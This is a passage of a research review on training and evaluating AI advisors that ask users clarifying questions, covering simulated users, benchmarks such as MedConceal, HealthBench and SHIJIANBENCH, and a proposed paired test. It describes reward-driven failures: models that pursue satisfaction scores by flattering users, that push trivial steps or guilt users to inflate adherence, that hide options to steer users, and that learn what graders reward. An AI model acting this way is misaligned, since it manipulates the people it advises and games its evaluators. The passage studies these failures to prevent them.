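Existing work covers some of what is needed. *TRACER* (2026) trains a simulated user on real conversations, including some the person abandoned, and compares its behavior with the real person's. But it follows people only until the conversation ends. In *MIMESIS* (2026), the simulated user also produces private thoughts, which the training turns into coaching notes on the replies of the model being trained. During conversations, that model sees only what the user says. With a similar design, a model could learn that a user who wrote "sounds good" was thinking they couldn't afford the plan.

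An advisor trained with unrealistic simulated users would learn the wrong behavior. Suh and colleagues found that role-playing models tend to be more cooperative than people. Such models would probably follow plans more closely than real users do. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) warns that a simulated user trained to cover its whole task may put all the information into its first message. An advisor trained with such users would never need to ask questions.

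### Too many questions

Rewarding a model for asking questions can lead it to ask when it should answer. After Wu and colleagues' training, their model asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions in a separate test, up from 16.3%. But the share of clear questions that it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%. One person in their study complained that the model asked for information they had already given. In ResidencyRL, the model tended to ask about every possible symptom until Liévin and colleagues added the penalty for long conversations.

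One remedy is to include in training many complete requests that the model should answer without asking anything. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, the trained model asked about only 5.2% of complete requests, compared with 42.8% when the researchers instructed the original model to ask more. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) gives a model the simpler task of working out what a speaker is referring to. Before training, the model asked in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. After learning from examples of correct decisions, it asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the others. Such examples are much harder to write for advice about health or money, where people may disagree about whether a question is necessary.

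Penalizing length is cruder, since it penalizes a pointless question as much as one about insulin. It would be better to compare each question's burden, including loss of privacy, with how much the answer could improve the plan. Zhang, Bao and colleagues give credit only for facts the final answer needs. They recommend that developers also limit what models may ask, check questions on sensitive subjects and let users decline to answer.

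### Learned suspicion

A model learns how users tend to behave from the simulated users in its training. Suppose 80% of them are nonadherent, and their answers about missed doses are as reliable as those of Haynes and colleagues' patients. About two thirds of the users who deny missing doses would then be nonadherent, so the model would be right to doubt them. Among the English patients with diabetes, of whom 8% were nonadherent, doubting such denials would be wrong about 96% of the time.

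A model that learns persistence from deceptive patients can also persist when it shouldn't. In one of Liévin and colleagues' cases, a woman demanded surgery for a self-diagnosed fistula. The trained model questioned her until she admitted that there was no fistula, and it kept asking about pregnancy although she repeatedly avoided the subject. A reviewing physician praised this persistence because surgery could endanger a pregnancy. It would be a fault with a dieter who doesn't want to discuss their weekends. ResidencyRL penalizes missed questions and missed danger signs, but has no penalty specifically for doubting an honest patient.

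Developers could write cases in pairs with the same opening message, one from a user who skips tablets and one from a user who takes them all. The model would lose points for accusing either user without evidence. Developers could also vary the share of users who hide something during training so that the model could not rely on a fixed rate. A model can learn to deal with concealment even if it makes up a small part of the training. ResidencyRL reduced missed danger signs in adversarial cases, although these made up only 2% of the mix. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) also found that training with users whose replies lost information prepared a model for such users no better than training with complete replies. But those users were not hiding anything, so the result may not apply to concealment.

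### Plans that please

If the reward depends on how satisfied the user is when the conversation ends, training can teach the model to avoid awkward questions and offer a plan that sounds easy. The user with high blood pressure might highly rate a model that never mentioned skipped tablets. Good questions and satisfaction sometimes go together, as in Wu and colleagues' study, but the people in that study were writing documents and had little to be embarrassed about.

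Scoring later results would reduce this temptation, and Li and colleagues provide some evidence that questions experts rate equally well can lead to different results. They trained one model on the six separate qualities of a question and another only on which questions were better overall. Medical experts preferred each model's questions to the original model's 59.4% of the time, but the model trained on separate qualities led to the correct answer in 87.8% of cases, compared with 83.8% for the other.

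AI judges have their own weaknesses. In ResidencyRL, an AI judge tended to score the trained model higher even when clinicians did not prefer it, probably because similar judges had been used in training. Developers could use different judges for training and testing, and regularly check both against human ratings.

### Adherence at the user's expense

Rewarding adherence itself would also create bad incentives. A user who completes all ten of their one-minute walks has perfect adherence but has walked for 10 minutes, while a user who completes three of five half-hour walks has 60% adherence but has walked for 90. A model could therefore raise its score by recommending trivial steps. It could also do so by making users feel guilty about stopping, or by discouraging them from giving up a goal they no longer care about.

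The reward should measure what the user gains by their own standards, and allow for those standards to change. Some simulated users should have good reasons to abandon the plan, such as a new job or a side effect, and the model should score well for helping them stop or adjust it. The warehouse workers who chose smaller boxes than the algorithm recommended show why departing from a recommendation should not automatically count as a failure.

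Even a reward based on the user's aims could encourage a model to steer users without telling them. If a simulated saver would choose the $500 plan and then abandon it, the model can improve its score by never mentioning that plan. A judge could subtract points unless the model discloses the larger plan and explains why it recommended the smaller one. But penalties may not be enough. ResidencyRL takes off 3 points, its largest single penalty, for an action marked in the case as dangerous for the patient. The model took such actions in 21.5% of adversarial cases before training and 16.5% after, a difference that chance could explain.

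## Measuring both ignoring and presuming

A test that counts only the facts an advisor misses favors an advisor that suspects everyone, and the scoring in Google's ResidencyRL tends to do this. But an advisor can get a perfect score on a test that counts only accusations by never mentioning skipped tablets. Recent tests each cover part of the problem, and a better test could combine them.

### Hidden concerns in MedConceal

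Han and colleagues built MedConceal's 300 cases from questions on a Reddit health forum. In each case, a simulated patient holds back fears, mistaken beliefs or practical problems. The team had 159 clinicians and five AI models talk to these patients, and gave both groups the same short summary of each case.

Every concern starts out hidden. The program that scores the clinician's messages keeps a running average, and once the average is high enough, the concern is revealed and the patient can talk about it. The concern counts as addressed only after the clinician has responded well to it in several messages in a row.

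The program gives no credit for questions that only name the test's categories of concern, which stops a model from working through them as a checklist. But real patients might willingly answer a blunt question about cost, so this rule could make some concerns harder to bring out than they would be in real life.

In the first of two tasks, the clinician or model tried to bring out as many concerns as possible and then listed them. In the second, called intervention, they had to address the patient's main concern and guide the patient toward a recommended plan. The clinicians' conversations averaged about eight turns, so Han and colleagues gave the models eight turns, then repeated the test with a limit of 20. The first two columns of figures below come from the first task at eight turns.

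| | Concerns revealed | Cases with a correct guess but no concern revealed | Successful interventions, 8 turns | Successful interventions, up to 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians (about 8 turns) | 55.8% | 22.7% | 42.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 27.0% | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 52.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.1% | 5.7% | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| Doctor-R1 | 34.8% | 39.7% | 15.0% | 42.7% |
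| GPT-5.2 | 24.7% | 54.0% | 7.7% | 12.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought out nearly as many concerns as the clinicians but was well behind them at addressing one. Doctor-R1, a model trained to question patients, matched the clinicians' rate of 42.7% when it had up to 20 turns, but it needed about 11 turns to address a concern, compared with about 7 for the clinicians.

People could do better than these clinicians did. The clinicians had ten minutes for each conversation and knew the patient was simulated, and about two thirds of them had one to five years of experience. Newer models have also replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

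An intervention counts as successful here if it addresses the main concern, whatever the patient would do the next day. Each case also has only one target plan, so if a patient is worried about cost and the advisor suggests an urgent-care clinic instead of the emergency department, the attempt can fail even if the patient accepts. An advisor that looks for a plan the patient can manage may therefore score lower than one that argues for the original plan.

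### Warm replies that skip the question

Although Doctor-R1 and the clinicians had the same success rate, they often succeeded with different patients. Both succeeded in 63 cases and both failed in 107. Only the clinicians succeeded in 65 cases, and only Doctor-R1 succeeded in another 65.

In the cases where only the clinicians succeeded, 89.4% of Doctor-R1's turns were reassurance or instructions, and 0.8% were questions about the patient's concerns. These conversations averaged 19 turns, so it had time to ask. Han and colleagues call this "prescribing before probing". In one case, a patient with a knee injury lived on a remote island. The clinician asked about cost and travel, then suggested a remote consultation. Doctor-R1 recommended an orthopedic examination from the start and never found out that the patient would struggle to get to one.

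Across all the intervention conversations, an AI evaluator rated 75.9% of Doctor-R1's turns as moderately or strongly empathetic, compared with 23.4% of the clinicians' turns. A test that scored only the tone of the replies would have put Doctor-R1 far ahead of the clinicians.

In the cases that only Doctor-R1 solved, it asked about concerns in 12.6% of its turns, compared with 6.0% for the clinicians. So whoever probed more tended to succeed, though the test partly creates this pattern by revealing concerns in response to good questions.

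### Guesses that nobody confirmed

An advisor can also name the right concern without learning it from the patient. Han and colleagues measure this with the matched-but-no-reveal rate, the share of cases in which at least one concern on the final list is correct although the program recorded no concern as revealed during the conversation. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 54.0%. If an advisor correctly guesses that a patient is worried about money, it gets credit for the answer but has no evidence about that patient, which is close to presuming.

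A low rate isn't necessarily good. OpenBioLLM-8B had a rate of 0.3%, but its lists contained only 8% of the patients' concerns, so it had few chances to guess correctly. Qwen-3.5-9B had a different problem. With up to 20 turns, it got patients to voice 93.4% of their concerns but listed only 6.4% of them.

The measure catches only correct guesses, while wrong ones show up as errors in the list. About 41% of the concerns that GPT-5.2 listed did not match a real one, compared with 28% for the clinicians. Some of the "guesses" may also have had support, since the AI judge that compared the lists was told to accept only concerns backed by the patient's own words. In those cases, the patient may have given a hint that the program didn't count as a disclosure. And because the list comes after the conversation, the measure cannot show whether the advisor said anything presumptuous to the patient.

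### Grading a single reply

OpenAI's HealthBench tests models on 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and an AI grader checks the model's reply against them. One of the benchmark's seven themes, context seeking, covers asking for missing information that the advice depends on.

According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), training that included examples of clinical questioning raised a model's context-seeking score on the harder HealthBench cases from 22.9 to 47.3 out of 100. The training also rewarded replies for meeting written criteria, much as HealthBench does, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what graders look for.

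Newer models don't always score higher. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) covers the mental health conversations in HealthBench. Claude Fable 5 scored 59.1% on them, slightly below Claude Opus 5 at 62.0%. These are overall scores, so they don't show which model was better at asking questions.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a comparison in which physicians reviewed 3,500 replies written by models and by other physicians. The reviewers found that GPT-5.5 Instant failed to ask for needed context less often than older models or the physicians who wrote replies. This seems to conflict with MedConceal, where clinicians did best, but GPT-5.5 Instant is newer than the models in MedConceal, and the tasks are different. The physicians in OpenAI's comparison had unlimited time to write replies to a conversation, while the clinicians in MedConceal had to keep a reluctant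 patient talking. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product.

HealthBench can show that a model asked a sensible question. But nobody answers the question, so the benchmark can't show whether the user would have told the truth or whether the model would have used the answer.

### Checking for overcorrection

A test of ignoring and presuming could borrow from *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, October 2026), a benchmark of everyday advice that measures how often a model comforts the user instead of helping with what they asked. Ariel and Laban call this goal displacement. For example, someone who has lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A displaced reply suggests taking time and leaning on friends but doesn't mention applying for unemployment benefits.

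A rater scores each reply by mentally deleting every sentence that only offers support and checking whether a useful answer remains. The two researchers scored 4,134 replies from 18 models to 230 requests about health, money, work, study and other subjects. In 130 of the requests, a fact such as a missed eligibility deadline made the obvious answer wrong, and half of these users were also distressed. Displacement on these requests ranged from 0% for five models, including GPT-5.4, to 37.7% for Llama 3 8B.

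A model could do well on those requests by always giving practical advice. Ariel and Laban therefore included 35 requests from people who wanted only comfort, and counted unwanted problem-solving as an error. DeepSeek-V3 had no displacement on the 130 requests but made this error 22.9% of the time, and Mistral 7B made it 41.9% of the time. Ariel and Laban report the two rates separately and warn against averaging them, because an average would hide which way a model errs. Another 65 requests contained neither distress nor a decisive fact, and almost no replies to them were displaced.

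The deletion test doesn't detect ignoring. A reply that explained three possible additional drugs to the user with high blood pressure, but ignored the skipped tablets, would pass because plenty of practical advice would remain. Ariel and Laban also score only the first reply, and they say a good score doesn't show that the advice is correct.

### Following people after the advice

None of these tests tracks what people do with the advice. *SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated investors by running the same investor through the same years of the Chinese fund market twice, once with an advisor and once without. The investor's money, personality and market conditions are identical in both runs, so the difference in results comes from the advice.

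The simulated investor consists of several language models. One makes proposals aimed at avoiding losses, another makes proposals aimed at gains, and a third bases its proposals on what other people are doing. A fourth compares these proposals and chooses each day whether to buy, sell, hold or consult the advisor. The advisor's messages change the investor's beliefs and trust, which affect later decisions.

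Gong and colleagues compared AI advisors with simple programs, including one that personalized its guidance using fixed rules about risk. They scored content on accuracy and personalization, and investors' results on returns and risk.

| Advisor | Content of the advice | Investors' results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 81.0 | 64.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 68.2 | 64.1 |
| Personalized rules | 56.3 | 64.9 |
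| Neutral information only | 15.4 | 61.0 |

DeepSeek V4's advice scored almost 25 points higher for content than the fixed rules did, but the investors it advised did no better than those who got the fixed rules. The three AI advisors' content scores differed by up to 13 points, but their investors' results hardly differed. An evaluator that read only the conversations would have greatly overestimated how much the higher-scoring advice helped.

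DeepSeek V4 still has the highest total score because the total includes content. The total also includes a measure of value to the business that provides the advice. A test meant to protect users should report that measure separately, since an advisor could score higher on it without helping users.

Gong and colleagues adjusted the simulated investors to match the overall behavior of 7,199 real users, then checked the match against users they had set aside. They compared how risky the portfolios were and how investors traded when the market moved. But these comparisons don't show that the simulated investors respond to *advice* as real people would, and Gong and colleagues did not test the advisors with real investors.

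### Whether simulated users behave like people

A simulated user who tells the advisor everything makes a poor test, because the advisor gets the decisive fact even if it asks a bad question. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) names oversharing and too little variety as the most common problems with patients simulated by language models.

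Clearer rules about disclosure seem to help keep simulated patients from revealing too much. Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, had psychology experts interview two versions of each of 30 simulated patients. In one version, the language model got only the case and an instruction to play the patient. In the other, it got a detailed profile that marked each fact as something to volunteer, mention when the subject came up, give only in answer to a direct question, or hold back at first. The experts noted excessive disclosure in 11 of the 30 plain versions and 3 of the 30 detailed ones. The profiles differed in other ways too, so the disclosure rules may not explain the whole improvement.

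*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) controls disclosure more tightly. One step identifies the fact the question is about, and the model that writes the patient's answer receives only that fact. If the question isn't about any fact in the profile, the patient reveals nothing new. This lets researchers trace every disclosure to a particular question. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the patient, Gemini 3.8 Flash diagnosed 71.1% of patients correctly in about 7 turns, and GPT-5.4 diagnosed 73.9% in about 15. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the patient, GPT-5.4 needed fewer than 11 turns, so the number of questions an advisor asks depends partly on which model plays the patient.

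Strict rules can also make a patient too guarded. When Han and colleagues slightly raised the amount of good questioning needed before the patient revealed a concern, Doctor-R1's success rate at eight turns fell from 15.0% to 2.3%. Doctor-R1 still did better than Qwen-3.5-9B, the other model they retested. The test is therefore better suited to comparing models than to showing that an advisor succeeds with 15% of patients.

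The concerns may also be inaccurate, because Han and colleagues reconstructed them from online posts and didn't ask the posters what they had kept from their doctors. People who post detailed questions on Reddit may be better at describing their problems than most patients, and many of the people an advisor needs to help don't use the forum.

AI judges add another source of error. In Ariel and Laban's study, outside raters agreed closely with the researchers about how badly a reply was displaced (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but they agreed less with two AI judges (0.49). *MedPsy* (2026) reports that HealthBench scores depended on how strict the AI grader was, though all three graders ranked five models in the same order. In *DIPSY*, the same model plays the patient and judges the conversation, so a misunderstanding could affect both the answers and the scores.

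More questions don't always bring much more information. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Dialogue That Heals*, had models interview simulated patients and then gave each transcript to GPT-5 to diagnose. GPT-5 diagnosed 69.2% of patients correctly from GPT-4o's interviews, which averaged 9.6 questions, and 67.2% from Gemini 2.5 Pro's, which averaged 6.7. It reached 85.2% when given the full case, so both interviewers had missed important facts. A test should therefore report both the number of questions and the information they brought out.

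Tests with real people have a different weakness. Mohammadi and colleagues also had their AI interviewers talk to 101 volunteers in Iran, and psychologists then reviewed the transcripts. Nobody interviewed the volunteers separately, so if a volunteer left out something important and the AI didn't ask about it, the psychologists wouldn't know either. With a simulated user, as with an actor posing as a patient, researchers know what the advisor missed.

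### A paired test

Paired cases could keep a model from learning suspicion in training, and they would also make a better test. Suppose two simulated users each send the opening message from the blood-pressure case. One takes both drugs every day and needs a third. The other takes them about three days a week because of side effects, and needs different drugs.

The advisor cannot tell from the first message which user it is talking to. If it assumes in its first reply that the user skips tablets, it is wrong about one of them and has no good evidence about the other. Its later advice to the two users should differ only because of what they tell it.

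The researchers would set each user's habits, and how readily the user discloses them, before the conversation. Some of the users who skip tablets would admit it when asked about the last seven days, some would admit it only after the advisor gave a reason for asking, and some would deny it. An accusation would make users less willing to talk. Mohta and colleagues already use a similar rule, in which a patient's trust falls when the clinician is dismissive and the patient withholds some facts until trust is high enough. One model should play the user and a different one should judge the advisor.

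As with a training reward based on what users do, the simulation would continue after the conversation, in this case for three months. The test would report:

- **facts discovered**, the share of conversations in which the advisor learns how often the user takes the tablets;
- **unfounded presumptions**, the share in which the advisor says or plans something that assumes skipped tablets before the user has given any evidence of it;
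- **questions asked**, including any that the user has already answered;
- **the plan's result**, given what each user then does.

Asking whether the user has missed any tablets would not count as presuming, but asking "Why do you keep missing your tablets?" would. People should check a sample of these judgments, since AI judges may have trouble with the distinction.

### Three advisors compared

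These numbers are invented to show how the test works. Suppose a third drug lowers systolic pressure by 10 points in the user who takes every tablet, but by only 2 in the user who skips most of them. Switching to drugs without the side effects lowers it by 12 points in the user who skips tablets and doesn't change it in the other. Assume the doctor agrees to any change the advisor suggests discussing.

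The first advisor never asks and always suggests a third drug. The second presumes that everyone is skipping tablets because of side effects and always suggests a switch. The third asks two questions, about the last seven days and about side effects, unless the user has already answered them. Of the users who skip tablets, 70% tell it the truth and get the switch. The other 30% deny skipping and get a third drug, so the average fall among all users who skip tablets is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9 points.

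| Illustration | Never asks | Presumes | Asks selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts discovered | 0% | 0% | 85% |
| Unfounded presumptions | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Questions per conversation | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fall in pressure, user who takes every tablet | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Fall in pressure, user who skips tablets | 2 | 12 | 9 |
| Average fall | 6 | 6 | 9.5 |

The first two advisors have the same average result, although one fails users who skip tablets and the other fails those who don't. A test that reported only the average would rate them equally, and one that included only users who skip tablets would rank the presuming advisor first.

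An advisor that always asked the same two questions would get the same scores as the third advisor. To tell them apart, the test needs a version of the careful user who already says in the opening message that they take both drugs every day and have no side effects. Like the requests for comfort in Ariel and Laban's benchmark, this version catches an advisor that has learned to ask too much.

Testing equal numbers of each kind of user makes both errors easy to see, but the average then represents a population in which half of users skip tablets. If only 8% do, as among the English patients with diabetes, the average fall is 9.4 points with the advisor that never asks, 1.0 with the one that presumes, and 9.9 with the one that asks selectively. Asking selectively then gains only about half a point per user over never asking, which may or may not be worth two questions. Developers should therefore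 report results for each kind of user and calculate the average for the people they expect to serve.

The results also depend on the assumption that 70% of users who skip tablets admit it. If only 20% did, the average fall in that group would be 4 points instead of 9. Researchers could replace this guess with data by recruiting people who already use electronic pill bottles and agree to share the records. Participants would ask the advisor their own questions, and the researchers would count how many of those who miss doses mention it. They could then adjust the simulated users to match, and follow the real users for three months to see which plans they keep to.
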